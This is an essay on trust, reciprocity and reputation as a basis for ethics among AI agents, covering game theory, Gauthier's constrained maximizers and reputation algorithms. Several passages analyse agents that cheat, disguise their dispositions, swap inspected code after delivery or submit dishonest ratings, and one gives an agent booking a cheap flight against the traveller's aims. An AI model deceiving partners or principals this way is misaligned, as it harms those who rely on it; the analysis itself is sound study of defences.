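# Trust and Reputation as a Basis for Ethics Among Artificial Agents and With Humans

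## The idea of an ethics based on trade

In a trade-based ethics, duties arise from exchange and reciprocity between agents, who enforce them by agreeing or refusing to deal with one another. Software that buys, sells and bargains would seem to have an incentive to behave well, since a program that breaks its agreements or attacks its former partners should eventually run short of partners.

The science-fiction novelist William Hertling stated the idea compactly in a short scene from his second novel. He posted the scene on his blog in December 2010, while he was still writing the book, and briefly explained how he had arrived at it. The artificial intelligences (AIs) in the story began as a trading civilisation, and they mostly deal with each other by swapping algorithms, processing time, network bandwidth and knowledge. Hertling worked out a code of ethics that beings with such a history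 might have. In the scene, Sister Stephens, a member of a council of AIs, suggests to the others that they have a system of ethics. They have to look up this unfamiliar human term, and then recognise it as what they call the Trade Guidelines.

The guidelines rank three qualities in a trading partner. The first is trustworthiness, which makes a trade more valuable because the partner is more likely to honour the terms. The second is peacefulness, because a peaceful partner is less likely to use the resources it gains to make war on the agent that supplied them. The third is what Hertling calls reputation, a summary of what an agent has contributed to the advancement of its species. A high reputation makes a trade more valuable because the partner may use its gains to benefit the whole species.

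Nothing in this list is a prohibition. The only punishment for an AI that breaks its word is worse terms next time. Hertling gives no figures for how much worse, or for how much trustworthiness makes up for a lack of peacefulness. The third quality also differs from the other two, which protect the trader directly. If a partner's good works are worth 3 units and the benefit spreads evenly over a thousand AIs, the agent that traded with it gets back 0.003 of a unit. A purely self-interested trader would have little reason to offer better terms for that, so the third criterion seems to work only if traders care about the group or get some further reward for favouring those who benefit it.

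At the end of the scene, Sister Stephens asks the council whether the guidelines apply to relations with humans, and adds that if they do, the AIs should try to maximise all three qualities for their species as a whole. The AIs grade one another individually, so a cheat mostly harms its own standing, but with humans they would share a single standing that any of them could damage. It is also unclear whose advancement would count under the third quality, since an AI that has served other AIs well may have done nothing for people.

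All this is a novelist's sketch, with no scoring method, no experiment and no argument that real AI systems would develop such a code. A later law article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, addresses something related to the sketch's last question. It argues that rights for AI systems could help keep humans and AIs at peace, because both sides would gain far more from trade than from war. It also considers the difficult question of whether very capable AIs would have a long-term interest in trading with humans.

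In Fourmilab's summary of Hertling's second novel, *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), a teenager writes an evolving computer virus whose variants begin to work together and eventually become conscious. Wayland (2012), in a review for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurists Society, describes how the new AIs barter among themselves and then trade with humans, until the most aggressive of them declare war. Neither review mentions the Trade Guidelines, so the blog post is the safer source for their wording. Wayland's remark that it takes only one AI to start a war does bear on Sister Stephens's question, since a collective reputation for peacefulness would not survive that.

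One word in the sketch needs care. Reputation usually means what a community believes or records about an agent's past conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry has it in this sense, in the observation that people who want the benefits of cooperation have reason to care about their reputations for keeping to its norms. Hertling's third quality is what an agent has done for its whole group, and contribution is a better name for it. The two can come apart. An AI that gave every other AI a faster compression algorithm and then defaulted on its debts would have made a large contribution and have a bad reputation among lenders, while a small trader that always paid on time might have an excellent reputation and no contribution to speak of. (Hertling's next novel, *The Last Firewall*, has a peer-reputation system for AIs, according to Fourmilab.)

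### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Agents can fail to make a deal that would leave all of them better off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls this a problem of cooperation, in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Agents whose interests coincide only need to understand each other, but trust, deception and commitment become problems when their interests are partly opposed. In one of the paper's examples, a car in busy traffic is trying to cross several lanes. A second car may be willing to make room, but only if the first commits to passing through the second car's lane rather than staying in it. The second car has to make room before it can see whether the first moves on.

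The standard model of such situations is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, yet if both testify, they serve longer than if both had kept silent. Agreements have the same structure whenever each party's best outcome is to cheat while the others keep their part.

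A simpler version, the donation game, fits trade well. One player may pay a cost *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. Let *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. The gift might be an idle hour of processing time that is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to an agent with a deadline. Each gift then creates a surplus of *b* − *c* = 2. If two agents, A and B, decide at the same moment whether to give to each other, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

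| | B gives | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B gives, A gets 2 by giving and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −1 by giving and 0 by withholding. Either way, A gets 1 more by withholding, because it keeps the processing time it would have given away. B can reason in the same way, and both end up with 0 when both could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma because withholding from a giver (3) beats mutual giving (2), which beats mutual withholding (0), which beats being the only one to give (−1). Any *b* larger than *c* produces the same order, as long as *c* is positive.

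In many trades, one party delivers first and bears the risk that the other won't. Suppose A gives first and B gives in return as agreed with probability *p*. A gives up *c* = 1 for certain and receives *b* = 3 with probability *p*, so the trade is worth 3*p* − 1 to A on average. This is 1.7 if B keeps nine agreements in ten and 0.5 if B keeps half. If B keeps only a fifth, the trade is worth −0.4 and A should refuse. A breaks even at *p* = *c*/*b*, which is one third here. The trade is worth more to A when B is more trustworthy, which is Hertling's first criterion.

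The game does not cover his other two criteria, peacefulness and contribution, because it ends when the payoffs arrive. B leaves with 2 if it kept the agreement and 3 if it cheated, and the model does not include what B does next. B could honour every contract and still spend the proceeds on weapons. The model would need to include the harm B could do to A with its gains to cover peacefulness, and benefits to agents who took no part in the trade to cover contribution.

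### Trust and reciprocity

In the sequential game, *p* is a fact about B that A can only estimate. Trustworthiness and trust differ in much the same way. Trustworthiness is how likely an agent is to keep an agreement, including when it would benefit from breaking it. B saves 1 by cheating, so A would learn little about what B will do now from a long record of promises that B gave up nothing by keeping. Trust is an agent's willingness to be vulnerable to another because it expects the other to act well. If A trusts too easily, it will deliver to partners who keep one agreement in five, and lose by doing so. If A is too cautious, it forgoes an expected 1.7 each time it turns away a partner with *p* = 0.9.

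This definition of trust follows one from 1998 by Rousseau and colleagues, which *Trust and Cooperation* adopts. Theirs describes trust as a psychological state. Whether software has psychological states is a hard question, but a trader doesn't need to answer it, because delivering first exposes A to loss whatever goes on inside A. The same article draws on a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, in which ability, benevolence and integrity make a partner seem trustworthy. B may intend to pay but fail because its servers are down, and A then loses just as much as if B had cheated, so *p* has to cover incompetence as well as dishonesty. Benevolence is the closest of the three to Hertling's peacefulness, but it requires more, since an agent can be harmless without wishing anyone well.

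Reciprocity links one exchange to the next. Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you. If giving help takes 1 from the helper and adds 3 to the recipient, and A helps B today and B helps A tomorrow, each ends up 2 better off. This works only if the two meet again and recognise each other. Indirect reciprocity means helping those known to have helped others. If A helps B, and C, who has never dealt with A, hears of it and helps A, then A is again 2 better off, although B has repaid nothing. C has to know how A treated someone else, and can learn this from A's reputation. Direct reciprocity can do little in a large population of traders, because most encounters are between strangers.

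Under Hertling's contribution criterion, AIs give better terms to agents that have helped others, because of the good those agents may do with their next gains. This resembles indirect reciprocity, but gratitude for past service is not part of Hertling's reasoning.

Unlike most software, his AIs also trade on their own account. Dafoe and colleagues expect that machine agents will often act on behalf of particular humans. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who has to answer for it. Gains from a trade then go to the principal, who may have little reason to care about a penalty that falls only on the agent.

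### Contracts, rules and consequences

Philosophers had a theory of morality as mutual advantage long before computers existed. Contractarian ethics derives moral norms from agreement among self-interested agents, each of whom does better under the norms than without them. The tradition goes back to Thomas Hobbes, and David Gauthier developed its most complete contemporary version, in which he tries to show that moral conduct is rational.

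Most people who imagine an ethical machine probably have one of two other approaches in mind. Rule-based machine ethics gives a machine stated duties or prohibitions, such as a ban on deceiving customers, which it must follow even when an exception would be advantageous. Consequentialist machine ethics has the machine choose the action with the best expected results, usually for everyone affected. What those people have done for the machine, or could do for it later, counts only if it changes the results.

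The donation game shows the difference. Suppose B has received its 3 and now owes A a gift. A rule-based machine with a duty to keep promises would give it. A consequentialist machine would too, because giving up 1 provides A with 3, but it would give just as readily if A had given it nothing. A trader under Hertling's guidelines would give if it cared about its terms in future trades.

Trade-based ethics is related to contractarian ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians give two motives for accepting morality: we are vulnerable to attack by others, and we can all gain by cooperating with them. Peacefulness corresponds to the first motive and trustworthiness to the second, while contribution has no obvious counterpart. Most contractarians ask which norms rational agents would accept in a hypothetical bargain, whereas Hertling's AIs set their terms trade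 by trade. Both views make the scope of morality depend on mutual benefit. In the contractarian tradition, justice is possible only where each individual stands to gain from cooperation, so on that view the answer to Sister Stephens depends on what humans have to offer.

Contractarians do not assume that anyone cares about other people or about morality as such, so they also have to show that keeping an agreement is rational for an agent that cares about neither. The Trade Guidelines skip this step. In the donation game, contractarians must find a reason for B, which has already received its 3, to give up the 1 it owes.

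## Why a self-interested agent would keep its agreements

### Repeated dealings

The simplest reason for B to give up the 1 it owes is that it wants to deal with A again. Suppose A and B play the donation game repeatedly, with a chance *w* of another round after each one. Both practise direct reciprocity, giving in the first round and after that only if the other gave in the previous round.

If B withholds once, it saves *c* = 1. A then withholds in the next round, which costs B the *b* = 3 it would have received, provided that there is a next round. B's average loss is *wb*, so cheating doesn't pay as long as *wb* is at least *c*, or

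*w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

With these payoffs, *w* must be at least 1/3. This matches the break-even point for delivering first, since in both cases an agent gives up *c* for a chance of *b*.

An agent that cheats in every round faces the same threshold. Two reciprocators each earn *b* − *c* per round and play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, so each can expect (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. The permanent cheat gets *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. Reciprocity does at least as well when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*. At *w* = 0.9 the partners play ten rounds on average, and a reciprocator can expect 20 while the cheat gets 3. At *w* = 0.2 the reciprocator can expect only 2.5, which is less than the cheat gets. Impatience raises the threshold. If B values a gain in the next round half as much as the same gain now, *w* has to be at least 2/3.

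None of this requires the agents to reason about the future. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports that evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread and others die out, also show that direct reciprocity is possible when the same individuals interact repeatedly.

The argument fails if both sides know which round is the last. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten. In the tenth, neither A nor B has future dealings to protect, so both withhold. Since nothing they do in the ninth round can change what happens in the tenth, they have no reason to give in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two agents that follow it fully never trade. Few partners know exactly when their dealings will end, but they come close when a contract has a fixed closing date or when one of them is a program that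 its owner plans to replace on a set date.

It also fails when a single betrayal is profitable enough. At *w* = 0.9, B's future dealings with A are worth 18 on average (0.9 × 20). If A pays in advance for an order that will cost B 25 to fill, B gains 7 by keeping the payment and delivering nothing, even if A never deals with it again. If the order can be delivered in parts, A can limit the danger by splitting it into instalments, so that B gains little by cheating on any one of them, but an order that B can only deliver whole leaves A exposed to the full loss.

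### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested reciprocity against cleverer strategies by inviting researchers to write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random (Philipps 1994, *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*). Axelrod held two tournaments, and the simplest program, Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move.

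Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent. In ten rounds of the donation game against a program that always withholds, it would lose only 1 point, in the first round, and the other program would gain 3. Against a copy of itself, it would gain 20. Tit for Tat won because it did well with programs that would cooperate and lost little to the rest. Axelrod concluded that a good strategy does not cheat first, responds promptly to cheating and then forgives it. Many of the experts had entered programs that scored worse because they were too competitive.

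These results support a trade-based ethics less strongly than they may seem to. Axelrod's programs met in pairs, and Philipps warns that larger groups might behave differently, especially if the members are anonymous, because a few parasites could attach themselves to a cooperative group. The programs also had to play everyone, whereas a trader can refuse a partner.

Reciprocity can work even between partners that don't recognise each other. Philipps mentions large predatory fish that let small fish clean their teeth. The predator can't tell its cleaners from other small fish and would eat them anywhere else, but it recognises the place where the cleaning happens. Two programs that always meet at the same network address could reciprocate in much the same way.

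Gauthier considered Tit for Tat morally neutral because an agent following it does whatever benefits it most in the long run, and so never has to restrain its self-interest. If B owes A a gift and they will never meet again, B has no reason under Tit for Tat to deliver it.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

In *Leviathan*, a character Hobbes calls the Foole argues that it is reasonable to break an agreement when doing so is profitable. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) recounts that Gauthier's attempt to answer the Foole begins from this passage. Gauthier's fullest answer is in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

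David Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever benefits it most, given what others are doing. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when cheating would benefit it more, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would. It cooperates only if the terms are reasonably fair and it expects to end up better off than it would on its own.

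Gauthier judges fairness by how much each side gives up relative to the most it could have gained. Under his rule of minimax relative concession, the parties choose the outcome that makes the largest proportional concession as small as possible. Suppose that A could gain at most 4 from a joint project and B at most 12, and that they can divide the gains in any proportion between those extremes. The rule gives A 2 and B 6, because each then concedes half of its best possible result. B gets three times as much as A, so fair terms need not be equal. Fair terms must also start from holdings that neither side acquired by worsening the other's position. In the donation game the players' positions are the same, so mutual giving is the obvious fair outcome.

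If every agent can see every other agent's disposition, two constrained maximizers recognise each other and earn 2 each. A straightforward maximizer earns nothing, because constrained maximizers see what it is and withhold, and other straightforward maximizers withhold anyway. An agent therefore does better as a constrained maximizer. If dispositions are completely hidden, it does better as a straightforward maximizer, because it can pass for a cooperator and collect 3. Gauthier concentrates on the case in between, where agents are "translucent" and others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

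Whether constraint pays then depends on three quantities. Let *m* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let *x* be the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to spot a straightforward maximizer and is exploited by it. Let *s* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. (Gauthier's own letters are *p*, *q* and *r*.)

A constrained maximizer meets another with probability *s*, and gains *b* − *c* if they recognise each other. It meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − *s*, and loses *c* if it is taken in. Its average payoff per meeting is

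*sm*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *s*)*xc*.

A straightforward maximizer gains only when it meets a constrained maximizer and fools it, so its average payoff is *sxb*. Constraint pays when the first amount is larger than the second. Dividing both by *sx* and rearranging gives

*m*/*x* > [*b* + *c*(1 − *s*)/*s*] / (*b* − *c*).

For *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the right-hand side is [3 + (1 − *s*)/*s*]/2.

In a population split evenly between constrained and straightforward maximizers, with *m* = 0.8 and *x* = 0.2, a constrained maximizer gains an average of 0.8 from its own kind and loses 0.1 to straightforward maximizers, for a net 0.7. A straightforward maximizer averages 0.3. The ratio *m*/*x* is 4, well above the formula's threshold of 2. If straightforward maximizers get better at disguising themselves and *x* rises to 0.5, their average rises to 0.75 and the constrained maximizers' average falls to 0.55,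 so cheating becomes the better policy.

Gauthier writes the condition on a scale where exploiting a partner is worth 1, being exploited 0, mutual cooperation *u*″ and no cooperation *u*′:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

On that scale the donation game has *u*′ = 1/4 and *u*″ = 3/4, which gives a threshold of 3/2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*), the same as before.

How reliable recognition must be depends heavily on the share of cooperators. When nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, recognition has to be only about one and a half times as likely as exploitation. The required ratio rises to six when a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, and to 51 when one in a hundred are. With *m* = 0.8 and *x* = 0.2, constraint is the better strategy only if more than a sixth of the population already practises it. At a tenth, a constrained maximizer would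 average −0.02 and would do better to stop trading. Gauthier's argument can explain why a cooperative community would stay cooperative, but it doesn't show how one could begin among agents that are nearly all cheats.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, then finds a deeper fault in it. In his view, the argument works for a single agent joining a population that follows fixed rules. But if the others are rational, they choose their dispositions too, and two rational agents would both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

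The difficulty shows up if A and B each have to choose a disposition before they meet. With *m* = 0.8 and *x* = 0.2, their average payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B constrained | B straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **A constrained** | 1.6, 1.6 | −0.2, 0.6 |
| **A straightforward** | 0.6, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

A should make the same choice it expects B to make. Choosing constraint yields 1.6 instead of 0.6 if B also chooses it, while being straightforward avoids a loss of 0.2 if B is straightforward. This is an improvement on the prisoner's dilemma, where withholding was best whatever the other did. A should choose constraint if it thinks the chance that B will do so is more than one in six. But B's choice depends on what it expects of A, and the calculation gives neither of them a reason to expect constraint from the other.

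### Danielson's programmed players

The philosopher Peter Danielson turned the argument into a computer experiment in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He had earlier written a strategy to defeat Tit for Tat, but it failed. He did not consider Tit for Tat moral, because it cooperates only for the sake of later rounds. He wanted players that could cooperate in a single encounter with no prospect of future gain.

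He wrote the players in Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic, so that they could recognise each other's strategies before moving. A player could work out how its partner would respond to a gift or a refusal. Players could also copy principles that did well, and strategies evolved through a roughly Darwinian process.

Philipps's account of the experiments focuses on four kinds of player. An unconditional cooperator gives to everyone. A straightforward maximizer exploits anyone who lets it. A conditional cooperator, which is Gauthier's constrained maximizer written as a program, gives to any partner that will give to it. Danielson added the reciprocal cooperator, which gives only to partners whose cooperation depends on its own. It therefore doesn't give to an unconditional cooperator, which will give to it regardless.

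The moral players did better than their amoral competitors in Danielson's tournaments. The donation game shows why, and also why the reciprocal cooperator has an edge. If each player meets one of every kind, including its own, the row player earns:

| | Unconditional | Straightforward | Conditional | Reciprocal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **Straightforward** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
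| **Conditional** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Reciprocal** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The reciprocal cooperator outscores the conditional cooperator only because of the unconditional cooperator. Without that player, the two tie at 4 and the straightforward maximizer gets nothing.

Gauthier objected that Danielson's reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson replied by asking what would happen in a whole society of such players. Gauthier's kinder conditional cooperators allow unconditional cooperators to survive, and straightforward maximizers survive by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, so the conditional cooperators indirectly help the maximizers. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the maximizers. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He thinks that when the rabbits are real people, the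 attempt to derive morality from rationality has plainly failed.

That verdict seems right about the reciprocal cooperator as a moral ideal, but it doesn't address Danielson's point about self-interest. If an agent can tell who will cooperate no matter what it does, Gauthier's reasoning gives it no motive to treat them fairly. In Philipps's example, a conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at an adequate price. A reciprocally cooperative merchant does so only if the buyer bargains for it, so it overcharges trusting customers even though it may never break a promise.

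Danielson also used the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The worst result for each driver comes when neither swerves, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the worst result is to be the only one to cooperate. Philipps gives the example of two Dutch farmers who live behind a dike that needs reinforcing before a storm. Either can save it alone, but this takes a lot of working time. If one farmer refuses to help, the other's best response is to do all the work himself, because a broken dike would ruin them both. A constrained maximizer protects itself in the prisoner's dilemma by refusing to cooperate with a cheat, but in Chicken that refusal leads to its worst result. Chicken rewards a player who gives way only to opponents who won't, a type Philipps calls the Bully.

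### Whether a useful disposition is worth acting on

Even where it pays to be a constrained maximizer, B would be better off keeping the 1 it owes when the time comes to give it up. Derek Parfit objected that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, and that the resulting acts are still irrational.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a case of this kind. An eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will leave you, for the next four hours, disposed to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!". You press it and take the money. Soon afterwards, your roommate shouts the word. It was rational to acquire the disposition, but Carlsmith leans towards thinking it isn't rational to pull out the hair. You already have the money, and you would gain nothing more by doing it.

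Gauthier replies that we should first judge whether a disposition is rational, and then judge actions by the disposition they come from. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when doing so leaves the agent worse off. If B had planned to keep the 1 when the moment came, it would not have been a constrained maximizer, and an A that could detect this would not have dealt with it.

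As a general principle, this proves too much, as the button shows. It is more convincing for trade, because of a difference Carlsmith points out. The eccentric pays for the button to be pressed, whatever happens later, whereas A pays B only if it expects B to keep its side of the agreement. Parfit's best-known example has the same structure. A driver will take a hitchhiker stranded in the desert to town only if he judges that the hitchhiker will pay on arrival, so a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never gets there. Carlsmith is content to pay in such cases and doesn't much mind whether we call it rational.

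He is more doubtful about another part of Gauthier's theory, which asks people to respect terms they would have agreed to in a bargain that never took place. A person would have accepted countless bargains under some circumstances or other, including one to tear out hair, and most of them bind nobody. This objection has less force for traders like A and B, who actually made a deal, but it applies again once someone extends the ethics to parties who never did.

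Gauthier later changed his account of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his work from 2013 describes the parties as rational cooperators instead of constrained maximizers. They consider only outcomes that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. In each of these outcomes, every party gets some share of the most it could gain from cooperating, and they choose the outcome where the smallest share is as large as possible. The parties are still self-interested, but acting rationally no longer means maximizing, so the account avoids the awkwardness of a maximizer that declines to maximize. The Foole could still ask why he should adopt this new idea of rationality when the old one lets him keep the 1.

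For software, much depends on who chooses the disposition and when. If a developer installs it and the agent can't change it, the important choice is which program to run, and the developer can decide that by comparing averages such as 0.7 and 0.3. Nobody has to persuade the program afterwards that paying is in its interest. But if the agent can revise its policy after A has delivered, B faces Parfit's problem again, because it already has the 3 and has a reason to keep the 1.

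### Agents that can read each other's code

Humans have to judge each other's dispositions from faces, gossip and past conduct, but programs could in principle show each other their source code, which is close to what Danielson's players did. In Gauthier's formula, perfect inspection moves *m* towards 1 and *x* towards 0, so constraint is advantageous even when cooperators are a small minority. Two cooperators could then trade safely even if they met only once.

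In a trade where A delivers first, only B's code needs to be open, because A has to know in advance whether B will pay, while B can see whether A has delivered. Inspection also answers the disposition objection more clearly. If A reads B's program and finds that it would keep the 1, A never hands over the 3, so a program that would cheat at the end can't get the benefit of being trustworthy.

However, an agent that reads another's program cannot always tell what it will do. Suppose A gives if B will give, and B gives if A will give. To predict B, A has to predict B's prediction of A, and the two can go on simulating each other forever. Each could instead give only if the other's code is identical to its own. This works for exact copies, but changing a single comment line would make two equally honest programs refuse each other. A more practical rule would accept any partner that A can prove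 will cooperate, though it would turn away some honest partners whose code is too complicated for the proof.

A also needs to know that the code it is shown is the code that will run. B could show A an honest program and replace it after delivery, or B's owner could override the program whenever a large payment arrives. A would need some guarantee that neither B nor its owner can change or override the program before the debt is paid. And if a large neural network makes B's decisions, A could have a complete copy of its weights and still know little about how it will behave when B would gain by cheating.

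Openness can also benefit agents that exploit or bully others. A reciprocal cooperator can use it to identify unconditional cooperators and exploit them. In the game of Chicken, a program that visibly cannot swerve forces every sensible opponent to swerve, so a bully gains from letting opponents see how it will act.

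## How trustworthiness is scored from past dealings

When A can't read B's code, or can't predict from it what B will do, A can still look at how B has behaved. A trader that delivers first needs to estimate *p*, the chance that its partner will keep the agreement, and it can do so from the partner's record.

### The Beta formula

The simplest estimate of *p* is the share of its agreements that B has kept. This works badly for short records, because an agent that has kept its only agreement gets 100% and a newcomer gets no score at all. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method for online commerce that avoids both problems. Applied to agreements, the formula is

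score = (kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2).

A newcomer starts with a score of 1/2, which rises to 2/3 if it keeps its first agreement or falls to 1/3 if it breaks that agreement. If B has kept eight agreements and broken two, it scores 9/12, or 0.75.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. A assumes that B keeps each agreement with the same unknown probability, regardless of what happened in the others, and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *k* kept agreements and *j* broken ones, the plausibility of each value *p* is proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʲ. This curve is called a beta distribution, and the score is its average.

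Suppose A would gain 10 from a trade if B honours the terms and lose 20 if B doesn't. If B's score is 0.75, the trade is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 to A on average, so A should take it. The break-even score is 2/3.

An agent that has kept two agreements and broken none also scores 0.75, but on much less evidence. Its true reliability has a 30% chance of being below the break-even point, compared with 23% for B. The extra uncertainty doesn't matter for a single trade, but it would if A were committing to a hundred trades with the same partner and couldn't afford a large loss. Cairn, a service through which AI agents rate tools, data sources and each other, therefore reports a confidence figure with each score and pulls scores based on little evidence towards 1/2. With the settings described in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026),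 and ignoring the age of the ratings, B would get 0.69 and the agent with two kept agreements 0.60. That ranking is sensible, but the Beta formula has already allowed for the short record, so A would be too cautious if it used 0.60 as its estimate of *p*.

So far the order of events has made no difference. If B's two breaches are its latest deals, A may suspect that B has changed. Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, which gives each deal a fixed fraction of the next one's weight. With a factor of 0.9, the latest breach counts as 1 and the one before it as 0.9, for a total of 1.9. The eight kept agreements count as 0.81 down to 0.39, for a total of 4.61. B's score is then 5.61/8.51, or about 0.66, and the trade loses A about 0.2 on average. If the breaches had been B's first two deals, its score would have been 0.79.

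A factor of 0.95 would give B 0.71, and the trade would be worth taking again. The decision therefore depends on the factor, which A has to choose based on how quickly it thinks its partners change. Forgetting also limits how high a score can get. With a factor of 0.9, even an endless record of kept agreements counts as only ten, so no agent can score above 11/12, or about 0.92. A would have to refuse any trade that required a higher score, even with a partner that had never broken an agreement.

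In all these calculations, A treats B as if B were a biased coin, but B may be choosing when to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making honest sales. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

One defence is to weight each deal by its value. Suppose B has kept eight deals worth 1 each, broken none, and now proposes a deal worth 20. If every deal counts equally, B scores 9/10, or 0.9. If a deal has to be worth 20 to count in full, the eight small ones count as 0.05 each and B scores 1.4/2.4, or 0.58. The lower score better reflects B's trustworthiness, because the small deals gave B little reason to cheat.

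The formula also depends on B keeping one identity and on the agent behind it staying the same. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) doubt that past results are a good guide to what agents built on large language models will do. In their example, an agent books a trip that lets the traveller attend a whole conference. The next time, it books the return flight for the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. The Beta formula allows for failures, so some inconsistency is no problem as long as failures remain about equally frequent in the kind of task A has in mind.

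### Reports from other agents

A will often have too few dealings with B to judge it by, or none at all. Jøsang and Ismail combine reports from different agents by adding up the counts. If A has seen B keep eight agreements and break two, and C reports that B kept all twenty of its agreements with C, B's score rises to 29/32, or 0.91. A must count each deal only once, so it has to watch for witnesses who are repeating each other's reports.

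C may also be unreliable. If C has given A *g* good pieces of advice and *h* bad ones, and reports *k* kept agreements and *j* broken ones, Jøsang and Ismail's rule reduces the *k* kept agreements to

2*gk* / [(*h* + 2)(*k* + *j* + 2) + 2*g*],

and the *j* broken ones in the same proportion. With eight good pieces of advice and two bad, C's twenty kept agreements count as about three, and B's score is 0.80 instead of 0.91. However many deals C claims to have had with B, its report can never count as more than four kept agreements. If A has no experience of C's advice, the report counts for nothing.

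In Jøsang and Ismail's system, a central service weights each report by the reporter's general reputation. This is risky because an agent that always pays its debts may still give a competitor an unfairly bad report.

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) also bases its scores on probabilities. Its model starts from A's own dealings, draws on third parties when A has too little experience, and allows for inaccuracy in their reports. A can check a third party by comparing its past reports with what happened next. If C has recommended agents at 0.9 and they then kept only half their agreements with A, A should give C's next 0.9 little weight, whether C was lying or simply has easier customers.

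*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) presents a model for markets where agents come and go and no central authority keeps records. To estimate how far agent A can trust agent B, the model combines A's own ratings of B, witness reports, references that B supplies, and rules about roles, such as that ordinary sellers usually deliver slightly lower quality than they promised. B will show only its best references, but they may be the only evidence A has if A has just arrived and knows nobody.

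Ratings in FIRE run from −1 to +1, and recent ones count for more. Each kind of evidence also has a reliability, which rises with the number of ratings and falls when they disagree. Suppose A has rated B +1 eight times and −1 twice. Ignoring recency, the average is 0.6. If A requires twenty ratings for full confidence, ten give a reliability of 0.5, and the disagreement among them lowers this to 0.34. If witnesses' ratings of B average −0.2 with a reliability of 0.68, weighting each average by its reliability gives (0.34 × 0.6 − 0.68 × 0.2)/1.02, or about 0.07. If A counts its own experience double, the result is 0.2.

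In a simulated market with 100 service providers, buyers that used FIRE gained about 40% more than buyers that used an older model, SPORAS, which treats all ratings alike. Buyers that chose at random did worst. Part of FIRE's advantage came from the simulation's design. Service got worse with distance, so a buyer's own experience was a better guide than reports from buyers elsewhere. All the agents reported honestly, so the test gives little evidence of how well FIRE would work with dishonest reports.

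Chard and colleagues simulated dishonest raters. When some agents gave every other agent the lowest possible score, the honest agents kept their good standing as long as the dishonest raters were in the minority. As the dishonest raters approached half the population, Cairn began to flag nearly all the honest agents as bad.

### EigenTrust

In a network of thousands, A may know nothing about B or any agent that has dealt with B. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina addressed this problem in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, which deals with file-sharing networks where anonymous users were spreading fake files. Their algorithm gives each peer a single trust value based on its history of uploads.

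Each peer first divides its trust among the others, in proportion to how many more good dealings than bad it has had with each. A peer's overall trust is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the overall trust of the peer that gave it. Praise from a trusted peer therefore counts for more. Suppose that A, B and C divide their trust like this:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
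|---|---|---|---|
| **From A** | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **From B** | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| **From C** | 1 | 0 | – |

Each value depends on the others, but they can all be found by repeated calculation. If all three start at 1/3, A's new value is 0.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 0.50, B's is 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.27, and C's is 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.23. These become the weights for the next round, and the process repeats until the values settle at 0.42 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.25 for C. Compared with the first round, B ends up higher because its support comes from A, the most trusted of the three, and A ends up lower because most of its support comes from C, the least trusted.

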